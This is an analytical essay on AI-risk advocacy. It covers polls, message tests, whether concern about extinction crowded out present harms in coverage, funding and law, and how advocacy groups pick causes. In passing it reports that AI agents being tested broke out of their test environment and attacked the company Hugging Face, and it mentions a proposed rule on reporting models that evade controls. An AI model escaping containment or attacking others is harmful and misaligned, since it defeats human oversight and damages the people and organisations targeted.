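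*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger survey by the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI risk. The foundation polled about 2,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland) in June 2025. Slightly more people worried about what AI would do to human relationships (60%) than about what it would do to jobs (57%). Among parents, 69% worried about their child forming a romantic relationship with an AI. The poll preceded the lawsuit over the suicide of Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who had confided in a chatbot, so parents may have become more worried since.

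The same respondents ranked AI itself low on a list of important problems, below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Trippenbach and colleagues think this is because people see AI as part of other problems. Somebody who fears that AI will take her job may well put "unemployment" at the top and "AI" near the bottom. A low ranking for AI therefore doesn't mean people care little about what it does.

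Loss of control is harder to poll because the phrase has more than one meaning. AI safety researchers use it for systems that humans can no longer correct or shut down. The British statement about losing control "over our lives" could also describe an unexplained automated benefits decision. Reports of the trend also conflict. Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work at Seismic, write that concern about loss of control has held steady at around 60% in various polls. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites Seismic's survey as showing a fall from 67% to 36% in two years. Until somebody reconciles these figures, they are poor evidence that warnings about extinction have backfired.

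People can also choose only from the harms the pollster thought of. In October 2025, the research group Clearer Thinking gave 403 people a list of 16 concerns about AI. The list did not include several concerns that became prominent while the study was running, such as the effects of data centres on local communities and children's access to inappropriate content.

### Which messages get people to act

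Two message tests have tried to find out which AI harms would prompt people to write to a politician, since people can worry about a harm for years without doing so.

The Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations ran the American test. In October 2025 they surveyed 1,063 people in the United States, using 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each question showed four messages picked at random, and respondents chose the ones that would make them most and least likely to act, for example by signing a petition. Everyone answered 15 questions, so the average respondent judged each message three or four times.

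In a test summarised in the Centre for Future Generations' *From catastrophic to concrete*, messages about jobs scored highest on average. The three messages about children also did well, and their scores varied least from one message to another. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal, mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Existential risk came last. The summary calls it the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics", but the full paper ranks it fourth out of six among 18- to 24-year-olds.

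These scores are relative, so a low score shows that people found other messages more compelling, which could happen whether all 18 messages worked well or none did. Participants also didn't actually sign anything. Because each theme had only three messages, one message could strongly affect a theme's score. A message about an AI therapist that made its user doubt reality did so badly that it lowered the score for the whole mental health theme, while the other two messages in that theme were picked as best and worst about equally often. Better messages about extinction might also have scored higher.

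Job loss may be a weaker cause than its score suggests. In focus groups, people cared deeply about losing work but seldom connected it with politics, and they often thought it was up to them to retrain.

Trippenbach and colleagues say they fear extinction from AI themselves, but their test results didn't favor the extinction message that had first moved them. The results did fit their paper's wider argument that campaigns on everyday harms can build pressure for rules that also limit catastrophic risk.

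The Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies social movements, ran the larger test, a preregistered, randomised trial with 3,467 British adults in March 2026. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, written by a technology founder who argues for a broader public campaign, reports the results. Participants read about AI harms, and the Lab then measured their willingness to act. Environmental harms scored 100 on its index, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14, the lowest score. By the end, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation. A top score of exactly 100 suggests that the Lab rescaled the index. If so, a score of 14 doesn't mean that 14% of people would act, or that extinction was a seventh as persuasive as environmental harms.

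In the funding proposal *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, the Lab's director, Nadel (2025), promised results that AI safety campaigners could "use immediately". The proposal also lists the Climate Emergency Fund among the Lab's recent funders and says that its founder had worked extensively with the climate protest group Extinction Rebellion. These ties may make readers wary of the finding that environmental harm came top, but preregistration left the Lab less freedom to choose a convenient analysis, and the result for extinction was unwelcome to many of the campaigners Nadel wanted to help. In an earlier article for Waging Nonviolence (2025), the Lab had described protests against particular uses of AI, such as facial recognition and military drones, as "disparate and localized", and it clearly hoped for something larger.

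Extinction ranked last in both tests, and jobs ranked well above it. The tests differed on how strong the jobs message was, but they compared it with different messages. Seismic left out the environment, which ranked first in the British trial, and the British trial left out harm to children from AI companions. The tests also differed in country and method. The harm that people mention first in polls is therefore not always the one most likely to make them act.

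*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* finds the same pattern in real protests. PauseAI, which campaigns on extinction risk, drew about 300 people to its largest protest, in London in February 2026. Around the same time, a petition in a small Pennsylvania town collected more than 1,800 signatures and stopped a data centre. The comparison is uneven because signing a petition takes much less time than joining a march. The townspeople also had a specific building to oppose and a realistic chance of winning. Perhaps people respond to demands they can win, whatever the harm. If so, a warning about extinction might do better with a concrete local demand attached. To show this, a test would have to vary the demand as well as the harm.

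Trippenbach and colleagues explain this differently. They argue that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and pay more attention to things that relate to their own lives. They admit that nobody has shown that these tendencies affect reactions to AI. Their account also has to explain why nuclear war, an existential threat, did mobilise the public. They answer that people in the 1980s had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and that many remembered the bombing of other cities.

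By that reasoning, warnings about AI could become more effective once people have real incidents to picture. One such incident came in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked the software company Hugging Face. In September, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported an online panic as millions of people discovered that leading AI researchers discuss the odds of human extinction. A resignation post by Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon had helped start the panic. Both message tests came before these events, so warnings about extinction might not score as badly today.

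An earlier pilot study by Noah Wilson, who favours public outreach on catastrophic risk, found some contrary evidence. After reading a three-minute article about superintelligence, 56% of participants were moderately or much more supportive of federal regulation of AI. That is a change in stated support, though, whereas the two message tests were about action.

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, objects to such testing altogether. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, Ng (2026) writes that he respects people who sincerely fear extinction, though he deeply disagrees with them. He criticises organisations that survey the public to find "whatever messages will turn people against AI". He describes a large study by an unnamed UK group, in which messages about extinction largely failed while those about warfare and the environment did better.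 This is probably the Social Change Lab's trial, which matches in country, size and results. But he also says that messages about harm to children motivate people, which fits Seismic's test better, so he may have had both in mind.

Testing a message doesn't make it insincere. A group that worries about five harms has good reason to begin with the one people will listen to. Ng's charge is stronger against a group that worries mainly about extinction but campaigns on jobs. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend something close to the second approach, though they do so publicly and explain why.

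Ng also thinks that people already greatly overestimate the environmental damage data centres do, and that companies which hired too many people during the pandemic now blame AI for layoffs. If he is right, some messages score well partly because people are misinformed, which tests of persuasiveness cannot detect. Ng has a stake in this debate, since his business depends on enthusiasm for AI. In the same letter he supports a White House proposal to override state laws that limit AI development.

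### Whether worry about jobs or children extends to catastrophe

If a campaign about chatbots and children led thousands of parents to write to their representatives, those parents might also support safety tests for the most powerful models, or they might want only an age limit on chatbots.

Trippenbach and colleagues hope that outrage over suicides linked to chatbots could lead to independent audits and to safety testing before release, which would also help against larger dangers. They compare this to how separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy eventually came together as "the environment". But they call the comparison a heuristic, not a prediction, and accept that campaigns may stall at age restrictions. Their survey didn't test whether a message about children changes people's views on catastrophic risk.

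Google searches provide weak evidence that concern about one AI harm might lead people to read about another. Trippenbach and colleagues report that searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the extinction statement and the British summit of 2023, then rose in August 2025 with news of Adam Raine's death. Searches for "AI extinction" also rose a little that month. The researchers treat this as a by-product of the interest in suicide, as one would expect if concern spreads in this way. But some people may look up everything about AI whenever it is in the news.

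Hoes and Gilardi could test this because one of their groups read only about immediate risks. But their article reports regression results only for the headlines about existential risk, so it leaves out the effect of headlines about immediate risks on concern about existential risk.

The Social Change Lab's petition can't settle the question either, because it was for AI regulation in general. People who had read about water use and people who had read about extinction could both sign it while wanting different laws.

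A better experiment would show some people a message about jobs, others a message about catastrophe, and others no message, then ask all of them whether they support specific measures, such as a retraining fund, an age limit for companion apps, and a rule that developers must report when a model evades its controls. If the message about jobs raised support only for the retraining fund, concern about jobs would not have carried over to other AI harms.

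Focus groups in the United States suggest that an audience will listen to warnings about present and future AI harms together. In July and August 2026 the research firm Engagious played messages to conservative and liberal men and women, who registered their reactions as they listened. The firm's *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes one narrative that worked with all of them. It begins with current problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, moves on to the Hugging Face attack, and finishes with future catastrophe. The present harms evidently didn't put these listeners off the final warning. But this result doesn't show that the present harms made that warning more convincing, since the warning might have worked as well alone.

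In the British survey on jobs and unrest by King's College London, 66% wanted tighter regulation of AI companies, 53% wanted retraining programmes and 53% wanted a tax on firms that replace workers with AI (Euronews, 2026). *More fear than hope*, a conference talk presenting the survey, reports that majorities also favour slowing down to protect jobs (Simperl, 2026).

Many people who fear extinction want AI development to slow down too. They and workers who want a slowdown to save their jobs could support the same bill, at least for a while. But the workers might lose interest once the government has guaranteed them retraining, whereas people who fear extinction would still want a slowdown.

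## Has attention to existential risk taken coverage, money or law from present harms?

Most people can worry about several AI harms at once, but in 2023 critics of the attention to existential risk were thinking mainly of institutions. That October, Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased software, said that putting hypothetical harms first "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention." The records of newspapers, foundations and legislatures can be checked for this shift.

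### Grunewald's test in 2023

Erich Grunewald, who worked in AI governance, complained that people on both sides answered this question confidently and that nobody had looked at the data. Late in 2023 he examined Google searches, Twitter followers, foundation grants and new policies. He disclosed that he was closer to the side worried about existential risk.

If attention to existential risk had crowded out other concerns, searches for those concerns should have fallen as searches for existential risk rose. Comparing the two directly would mislead, because the arrival of ChatGPT and GPT-4 raised interest in almost everything about AI. Grunewald therefore used searches since January 2022 to build a simple causal model in which general interest in AI affects both interest in existential risk and interest in a topic such as copyright. After adjusting for general interest in AI, he treated any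 remaining link between the two as the effect of interest in existential risk on interest in the other topic.

Grunewald measured effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how much searches for a topic usually vary. For ten of his 14 topics, he couldn't distinguish the effect from zero. Among the other four, a rise of one standard deviation in existential-risk searches went with a fall of 0.3 for copyright and 0.1 for the phrase "AI ethics", and a rise of 0.3 for the Algorithmic Justice League and 0.4 for Emily Bender, a co-author of the "Stochastic Parrots" paper. These effects are modest. A rise of 0.3 moves a topic from the middle of its usual range to about the 62nd percentile. Grunewald named only copyright as a topic that may have lost attention, but his margin of error for "AI ethics" also excludes zero.

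The model works only if everything else that affects searches for existential risk is unrelated to everything else that affects searches for copyright, which is a strong assumption. For example, students may search for "copyright" less in early summer, and extinction was in the news in early summer 2023, so a seasonal drop would look like crowding out. Most searches for copyright also have nothing to do with AI. Grunewald thought that hidden influences of this kind were likely, and called the evidence weak for that reason. As a check, he tested whether existential-risk searches raised interest in five well-known AI safety advocates, as they should if the model works. They did for four, but they raised interest in Bender, one of the safety camp's sharpest critics, more than in any of the five.

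Searches for copyright were still 1.3 standard deviations higher after spring 2023 than in the months before. If the model is right, they would have risen further without the alarm about extinction.

Bender and two other critics, Meredith Whittaker and Arvind Narayanan, gained Twitter followers unusually fast during or just after the extinction debate. Grunewald took this as a sign that attention to present harms had held up. But a follower count doesn't show why people followed. A critic who spends a month telling journalists why she doesn't believe AI will cause human extinction may gain a large audience while having less time to talk about biased software.

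### News coverage

Crowding out would mean that editors ran fewer stories about present harms than they would have without the stories about extinction. The main content analyses measure only how much coverage each harm received.

The broadest study is *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), which collected English-language news from January 2022 to October 2024. It used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to identify and sort the negative effects of AI that each article described, and found such effects in 16,312 articles from 27 countries. An article could count under several headings, so the shares below add up to more than 100%.

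| Type of harm | Share of articles describing any harm |
|---|---|
| Societal, including job losses and political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, including privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, including over-reliance and emotional harm | 14.2% |
| Content safety, including child abuse images | 8.3% |
| Existential | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

Discrimination alone appeared in 13.0% of the articles, nearly twice as many as existential risk. Even if every article that mentioned existential risk had replaced one about another harm, those other harms would have lost only about one story in fourteen. Campaigners on data centres have a stronger complaint, since existential risk appeared almost four times as often as environmental damage.

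These figures combine nearly three years of coverage, so they would hide a few weeks in which extinction dominated the front pages. Allaham and colleagues could also retrieve only about a quarter of the articles they wanted, partly because of paywalls, which probably excluded some of the newspapers that politicians read. And when they checked GPT-4o's sorting against their own on 1,060 examples, it had put 14.6% in plainly the wrong category.

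Right-wing outlets mentioned existential risk more often than left-wing ones (9.1% versus 6.8%) and the environment less often (0.7% versus 2.4%). Editors' politics could explain both differences without any trade-off between the two topics. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) found that coverage differed between countries for every category of risk except privacy and security, so a pattern in American newspapers may not hold elsewhere.

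Two newspaper studies give different impressions of how prominent the fear of catastrophe is in AI coverage. *Disappointment or hype?* (2026), an analysis of three American dailies, found that they stressed everyday uses and current impacts over speculative futures. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study of three newspapers, which often compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate change. Both findings can be true, because a long article about a chatbot can include a single line comparing AI to nuclear weapons.

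Reports of AI incidents have increased. The AI Incident Database, which relies heavily on news stories, recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*. A similar monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) recorded 435 incidents in a single month at the start of 2026.

It is less clear whether such reports have kept pace with other AI news. A note on the OECD's monitor says that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, while *AI Incidents Analysis and Trends* (2026), a conference talk about the same monitor, says that the share is stable. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the reports into 14 themes and finds that some take up a growing share of coverage and others a shrinking one. The monitor also counts "hazards",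 which have not yet caused harm but might. One entry is a warning that advanced AI could cause a global collapse in asset prices. A rising total could therefore include more talk of catastrophe as well as more harm.

Product news takes far more space than existential risk does. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* cites the institute's 2018 study of the British press, in which nearly 60% of articles about AI were tied to companies' products, initiatives or announcements. Allaham and colleagues used GPT-4o to identify negative effects in their sample of articles on AI, and it found none in about 62% of them. An editor who wanted more room for stories about discrimination could get most of it by running less product news.

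### Money

Grunewald found no sign that the Ford and MacArthur foundations, two of the main supporters of groups working on present harms, gave those groups less because money went to catastrophic risk. In 2021 Ford gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, three months after the extinction statement, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, or about four times as much a year. Ford's grant to DAIR also grew, from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two. Grunewald cautioned that foundations take months to decide on grants, so a change in mood might not yet have affected their giving.

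Foundations have since promised much more. In November 2023, ten of them in the United States announced more than $200 million for work on AI's current harms. In October 2025, a coalition that included Ford and MacArthur launched Humanity AI, a five-year, $500 million programme on democracy, education, culture, labour and security, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers' Influence* (2025) reports that the donors wanted to reduce the influence of AI's wealthy developers. The coalition's shared fund is much smaller than $500 million. The Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026) reports that by May 2026 the fund had awarded $8 million and set aside another $10 million for an open call.

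Money for AI safety is growing faster. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) from Manifund, which also makes grants, lists donations from the main donors totaling about $566 million in 2025 and a projected $1.85 billion in 2026. Humanity AI's pledge averages $100 million a year. The largest donor to AI safety, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), made a single grant of $160 million in 2026. The AI Now Institute, one of the best-known critics of the industry, got $500,000 from Humanity AI, according to the Ford Foundation's announcement of the grants.

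Safety funding has grown, but these totals exaggerate the growth. Coefficient's $1 billion for 2026 covers all catastrophic risks, including pandemics, while its $409 million for 2025 adds up published grants from two funds. Some money appears twice because one donor passes it to another. Forecasts also change a lot within months. An earlier edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* forecast that Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, would direct $350 million in 2026, based on doubling the total for the first half of the year. The November edition put the figure at $200 million.

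The labels also don't separate the two causes cleanly. The OpenAI Foundation, which Manifund expects to give $250 million in 2026, includes AI's effects on young people in its programme. On the present-harms side, Humanity AI's pledge leaves out what unions, civil rights groups and universities spend on AI from their general budgets. The funding gap between the two causes is therefore unknown, though probably wide.

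A wide funding gap would not show that one cause took the other's money. Most of Coefficient's money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna, who also fund global health. If AI safety has drawn on money that would have gone elsewhere, health programmes in poor countries are more likely to have lost funding than campaigns against biased software. *Historical EA funding data 2025 update* (2025), a tally of grants by donors linked to effective altruism, reported a squeeze on global health funding in 2025, though its figures for that year were rough and later data changed some of its conclusions. Money invested in AI can also end up funding global health. Coefficient said in October 2026 that, by default, it gives its shares in the AI and biosecurity companies it invests in to the Against Malaria Foundation.

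The effect on new donors and recruits is harder to measure. Someone who made a fortune from AI last year has no record of giving to compare with. In September 2026 Coefficient invited founders to start new AI safety organisations, offering $200,000 to more than $200 million, and it automatically rejects proposals unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI. A talented graduate who might have started a group to help workers dismissed by software now has a strong financial reason to start an AI safety organisation instead. If she does, no existing group loses a grant, so the loss doesn't appear in any group's accounts.

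### Research

The best evidence on how AI ethics and AI safety researchers relate to each other is a co-authorship study that Roytburg and Miller published in December 2025. They put the share of collaborations within one community at 83.1%. They selected 6,442 papers from 102,329 published at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, then built a network of the 4,564 authors who had at least two papers, linking any two who had written a paper together.

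They also measured how many links separate researchers in one community from those in the other. Five or fewer links connected 16.9% of these pairs, compared with 21.5% when they randomly shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" among the same authors. The two communities are somewhat further apart than they would be by chance.

Roytburg and Miller give more weight to how few people connect the ethics and safety communities. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest paths between the two communities, but the figure was still 52.9% when the community labels were shuffled. Most of this dependence on a few people therefore comes from the structure of academic networks, in which a few prolific authors connect everyone, and only a little comes from the division between ethics and safety.

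None of this is evidence of crowding out, since two fields can both grow without any contact. Crowding out in research would mean fewer ethics papers, jobs or grants than there would otherwise have been, or researchers leaving ethics for safety. It could even happen through collaboration, if an ethics researcher joined a safety project and dropped her own. Separation might protect a field, since groups that share no students, projects or funders have less to compete for.

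The paper counts show no collapse of ethics research. Over six years, 2,959 papers had only ethics keywords, 2,874 had only safety keywords and 609 had both. But six-year totals can't show a trend, so they don't answer the complaint in *Whose Safety?* that safety is overtaking ethics. Even if it is, a conference's shift from papers on fairness to papers on jailbreaks wouldn't necessarily mean that researchers had become more concerned about existential risk.

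### Summits and laws

Official agendas are the clearest examples of limited space for discussing AI harms. The British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 had four roundtables on risk. Three covered subjects related to existential risk: misuse, unpredictable advances and loss of control. The fourth had to cover democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness and equality.

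Grunewald accepted this as some evidence of crowding out. The organisers argued that an international meeting should deal with dangers that cross borders, and that other international bodies and national governments were already dealing with bias, misinformation and lost jobs. That division of labour is reasonable if someone is in fact dealing with those harms.

The next summits had different priorities. The Paris summit in February 2025 included the future of work among its five themes, and the New Delhi summit a year later was organised around "people, planet and progress". The British government, however, renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and announced that the institute would not focus on bias. This put one group of harms outside a public body's remit, which is closer to Buolamwini's complaint than anything in the news data. But the government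 gave national security and crime as its reasons, and the new name sounded less like that of a project about extinction.

Laws can cover both existential risk and present harms more easily than summits can, because a legislature can add a clause or pass another bill. The table compares what some of the main measures cover.

| Measure | Catastrophic risk | Present harms |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order, October 2023 (revoked January 2025) | Developers of the most powerful models had to report safety tests | Bias, fraud, privacy and job displacement |
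| EU AI Act, 2024 | Extra duties for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" | Bans on practices such as social scoring; duties for AI used in hiring, credit and education |
| California, signed in 2025 | Developers of frontier models must publish safety plans and report serious incidents | Companion chatbots must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts |
| New York, signed in 2025 | The RAISE Act requires safety plans and incident reports for frontier models | AI companions must respond to signs of suicidal thinking |
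| Illinois, in force since January 2026 | None | A ban on discrimination through AI in hiring, promotion and dismissal |

President Biden's executive order fits poorly with the distraction hypothesis. He issued it at the height of the extinction debate, and Buolamwini herself called it "quite comprehensive". Members of Congress introduced bills that year on deepfakes, workers' rights, privacy and election interference. Introducing a bill takes little effort, but in May 2025 President Trump signed a law on one present harm. The Take It Down Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI.

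Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, on the argument that America had to build AI faster. This ended both the reporting rules for powerful models and the order's work on civil rights. If the two concerns had been competing for a fixed amount of official attention, a defeat for one should have left more for the other.

The EU AI Act allows a better comparison, because the European Commission wrote its first draft in April 2021, two years before the public quarrel. That draft dealt almost entirely with particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants and scoring people for credit. The 2023 debate took place while the law was being negotiated, and a group of members of the European Parliament answered the pause letter with their own. They called for action on very powerful AI but distanced themselves from the more alarmist claims. Legislators added protections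 against both kinds of harm. The final law gained a chapter on general-purpose models and banned several practices that the draft had allowed, such as reading workers' emotions and collecting facial images in bulk from the internet.

Later events fit that argument less well. The duties on general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the EU has postponed the duties on hiring, credit and similar uses until December 2027 at the earliest, though the same amendment banned AI-made intimate images and child abuse material. A campaigner against discrimination could say that Europe dealt with speculative dangers first. The Commission said the technical standards companies needed weren't ready, and businesses had lobbied hard for a delay, but these reasons have little to do with extinction.

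In the autumn of 2025, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed a law on frontier models that defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. He had vetoed a stronger bill on frontier models a year earlier. He also signed a milder bill on companion chatbots but vetoed one that would have put stricter limits on children's chatbots. He vetoed a bill that would have limited employers' use of software to discipline and dismiss workers, and accepted no lighter version. In each area he rejected the version that businesses disliked most. Employers' objections are a better explanation for the workplace veto than competition from the frontier bill.

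Child safety has had especially strong support in American politics. When the White House moved in December 2025 to override state AI laws, it asked Congress to leave child-safety rules in place but did not ask it to do the same for laws on frontier models.

### What would have happened otherwise

The case for crowding out is stronger where seats are limited and where people are choosing careers than it is in newspaper coverage. Three of the four risk roundtables at Bletchley were about catastrophic risk. Britain's best-resourced AI institute doesn't focus on bias. Donors have built a large and well-paid profession around catastrophic risk, while critics of the industry compete for grants a fraction of the size. These advantages could reinforce one another. Institutes train the experts whom ministers later consult, so an early imbalance may last long after news coverage has changed.

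Nobody has identified a newspaper, foundation or legislature that cut its work on present harms to deal with extinction. The Ford Foundation increased its grants, reported incidents rose, and European legislators lengthened their list of banned practices during the months when the critics expected them to be distracted. Where protections stalled, in Washington, Brussels and Sacramento, there was usually an obvious opponent who disliked all regulation.

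Nobody can observe the same period without the pause letter and the extinction statement, which weakens some of each side's favourite arguments. Critics point to Bletchley, but without the fear of catastrophe there might have been no summit, and so no roundtable on fairness. Defenders point to Biden's order, but the White House had already published a "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights", on discrimination and privacy, in October 2022, and might have issued an order on those subjects anyway, perhaps a stronger one. The evidence makes a large, general diversion of attention unlikely, but it can't rule out a smaller one or show that alarm about extinction helped other causes.

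Better evidence would have to come from records of what institutions turned down. A foundation's rejected applications would show whether proposals on discrimination lost to proposals on catastrophe, and a committee's discarded hearing plans would show whether the same happened in lawmaking. But newspapers and legislatures rarely publish what they decided not to do.

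## How do advocacy groups decide which harms to campaign on?

AI causes, or might cause, many more harms than any one organisation can campaign on. A harm usually becomes the subject of a campaign in stages. Somebody notices and names it, then works out who is to blame and what would put it right. An established organisation then decides whether to take the issue up and, if it does, later decides whether to carry on. A harm can get stuck at any stage, and its seriousness only partly explains how far it goes.

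### From a grievance to a campaign

In sociology, a "frame" is a way of presenting an issue that identifies the problem, who is responsible and what should be done. David Snow and Robert Benford argued in 1988 that organisers have to supply a diagnosis, a remedy and a reason to act. Suppose a man of 55 applies for forty jobs and each application is rejected within minutes. He may blame bad luck. If he learns that the same screening software rejected most other applicants over 50, he has a name for the problem (age discrimination), a company to blame and a possible remedy, such as compulsory audits. He still needs a reason to think that joining a campaign would help.

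Two years earlier, Snow, Benford and two colleagues used fieldwork among peace campaigners, neighbourhood groups and two religious movements to describe "frame alignment", which means fitting a group's message to what potential supporters already believe. Organisers can reach people who already agree with them but aren't yet organised ("bridging"), or stress a value those people hold ("amplification"). They can also add concerns that matter to potential supporters but are incidental to the group's original aim ("extension"), or try to change how people understand a familiar situation ("transformation"). The fieldwork showed organisers doing all four, but it couldn't show which worked best.

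Campaigning takes time and money. John McCarthy and Mayer Zald centred their resource mobilisation theory on this in a 1977 paper that proposed hypotheses but didn't test them. They argued that most societies always have enough discontent to supply a movement, so movements depend more on somebody gathering money, staff and volunteers than on grievances getting worse. Much of the money comes from "conscience constituents", sympathisers who won't benefit directly if the campaign succeeds. A group that depends on them has to choose harms they care about. By this reasoning, two AI harms of equal size could get very different campaigns if only one of them worries wealthy people.

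### How "killer robots" became a cause

The best-studied case of agenda-setting by advocacy groups involves AI in the form of autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person deciding on each attack. In *Vetting the Advocacy Agenda*, the political scientist Charli Carpenter (2011) asked why campaigners take up some weapons and ignore others that seem just as troubling. She compared landmines and blinding lasers, which treaties now ban, with depleted uranium and autonomous weapons, which campaigners were then mostly ignoring. She concluded that much depends on the organisations with the most connections to others in the field. A reviewer at E-International Relations calls these organisations "gatekeepers" and gives Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International as examples.

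Human Rights Watch changed its mind about autonomous weapons soon afterwards. The roboticist Noel Sharkey and his colleagues had been promoting a ban since 2007 without much success, Carpenter recounted on the politics blog Duck of Minerva. In 2012 Human Rights Watch published a report on the subject, and within a few years there was a global campaign. Carpenter noted in another post on the blog that other groups, which had avoided the issue for years, joined readily once the Red Cross acknowledged it and Human Rights Watch took the lead.

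Neither the number of victims nor public concern explains the choice. Carpenter pointed out in *The Politics of Advocacy*, published in World Politics Review, that the weapons did not yet exist and that the public had barely heard of them. Campaigners could have chosen depleted uranium, which was said to be harming thousands of people in war zones, or remotely piloted drones, which were already controversial. For her book *“Lost” Causes*, Carpenter used surveys, focus groups and an analysis of campaigners' websites to find out how they choose issues. The leaders of established groups judged a proposed issue partly on its merits, but also on who was proposing it and how it connected with organisations and issues they already knew. Human Rights Watch had already helped to win treaties against landmines and cluster munitions, so a treaty against another weapon was familiar work.

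The campaign against autonomous weapons, a speculative harm, can't have been the original reason campaigners neglected depleted uranium, a present one, because they were already neglecting both in 2011. The campaign may have made depleted uranium harder to take up later, but Carpenter's comparison doesn't show whether it did.

Gatekeepers also decide whether to continue a campaign. By 2022 governments had been discussing autonomous weapons for years in a United Nations forum where every decision needs consensus. Human Rights Watch (2022) concluded that the talks were "going nowhere" but kept campaigning, asking governments to negotiate a treaty elsewhere, with majority voting and a deadline. An organisation that has spent ten years building expertise on an issue has good reason to try a different method before moving to another issue.

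The campaign against data centres spread in a similar way. Residents in many towns were already fighting particular projects when, in 2025, the environmental group Food & Water Watch became the first national organisation in the United States to demand a halt to all new ones. Hundreds of other groups then made the same demand, according to Common Dreams' *With First-of-Its-Kind Bill, Sanders and AOC Propose Moratorium*. Unlike Sharkey, the residents had got results without a gatekeeper. The same article cites an estimate that local opposition blocked or delayed $64 billion worth of projects between May 2024 and March 2025. Town councils can refuse permits without the national governments that would have to agree to a weapons ban, so gatekeepers probably matter more for remedies that need national or international action, which would include most remedies for loss of control.

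### Specialists, and the people they leave out

Once a movement has many organisations, each has reasons to specialise. Groups that do the same thing compete for the same members and grants, and new ones find it harder to survive. Sandra Levitsky (2007), in *Niche Activism*, studied relations between organisations in Chicago's gay, lesbian, bisexual and transgender movement and found that shared beliefs mattered as well as competition. Activists could fit organisations with very different approaches into a single idea of what their movement was.

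If AI campaigners see themselves as dividing up the work, a group may say nothing about a harm because another group is better at dealing with it. A union that never mentions biological weapons doesn't necessarily think they are unimportant. Some of the accusations made in 2023 treated an omission as a dismissal, and Levitsky's study is a reason to be careful about drawing that conclusion. But dividing up the work protects people only from the harms that some group takes on.

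In *Do Interest Groups Represent the Disadvantaged?* (2006), Dara Strolovitch studied American organisations that represent marginalised groups, such as women, racial minorities and the poor. She surveyed almost 300 organisations and interviewed the officers of forty, according to her summary for the Scholars Strategy Network. The organisations were substantially less active on issues that affected their disadvantaged members, such as low-income women, than on issues that affected their better-off members. Most officers sincerely wanted to represent everyone, but they tended to treat a problem of disadvantaged members as narrow and a problem of advantaged members as one that concerned the whole membership, even when it affected no more people.

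The finding has held up well. *Intersectional Advocacy and Activism in Time and Under Stress*, a later conference abstract by Strolovitch, describes a large body of work that agrees with it. Exceptions include organisations for survivors of gender-based violence. A researcher for the Center for American Women and Politics interviewed 43 of their leaders, who deliberately campaign to link policies because their members' problems fall between them. Outside conditions matter too. Research on state-level groups, described on an LSE blog, found that they gave more attention to disadvantage where more women sat in the state legislature and where legislators had longer sessions, better pay and more staff.

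Nobody seems to have repeated Strolovitch's survey for AI. Her finding suggests that a group campaigning on "AI and jobs" would tend to hear from programmers and illustrators before it heard from warehouse workers whose shifts are set by software. It also helps explain why critics such as Buolamwini resented the attention to extinction. Extinction would affect everybody, so it is easy to present as a universal concern. A faulty system for detecting benefit fraud affects only claimants, and even sympathetic organisations may treat it as a minor issue.

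### What guides four kinds of AI group

The actors' union SAG-AFTRA chooses issues based on what happens to its members at work, because they pay its dues, elect its leaders and vote on its contracts. When American screen actors went on strike for 118 days in 2023, one of their fears was that studios would scan performers once and then reuse their likenesses. The agreement that ended the strike required consent and pay for digital replicas. An expiring contract also gives a union an unusually reliable chance to press its demands, since employers have to negotiate by a known date. SAG-AFTRA didn't need to estimate the probability of extinction to do any of this, though it later endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) alongside groups that campaign on extinction risk.

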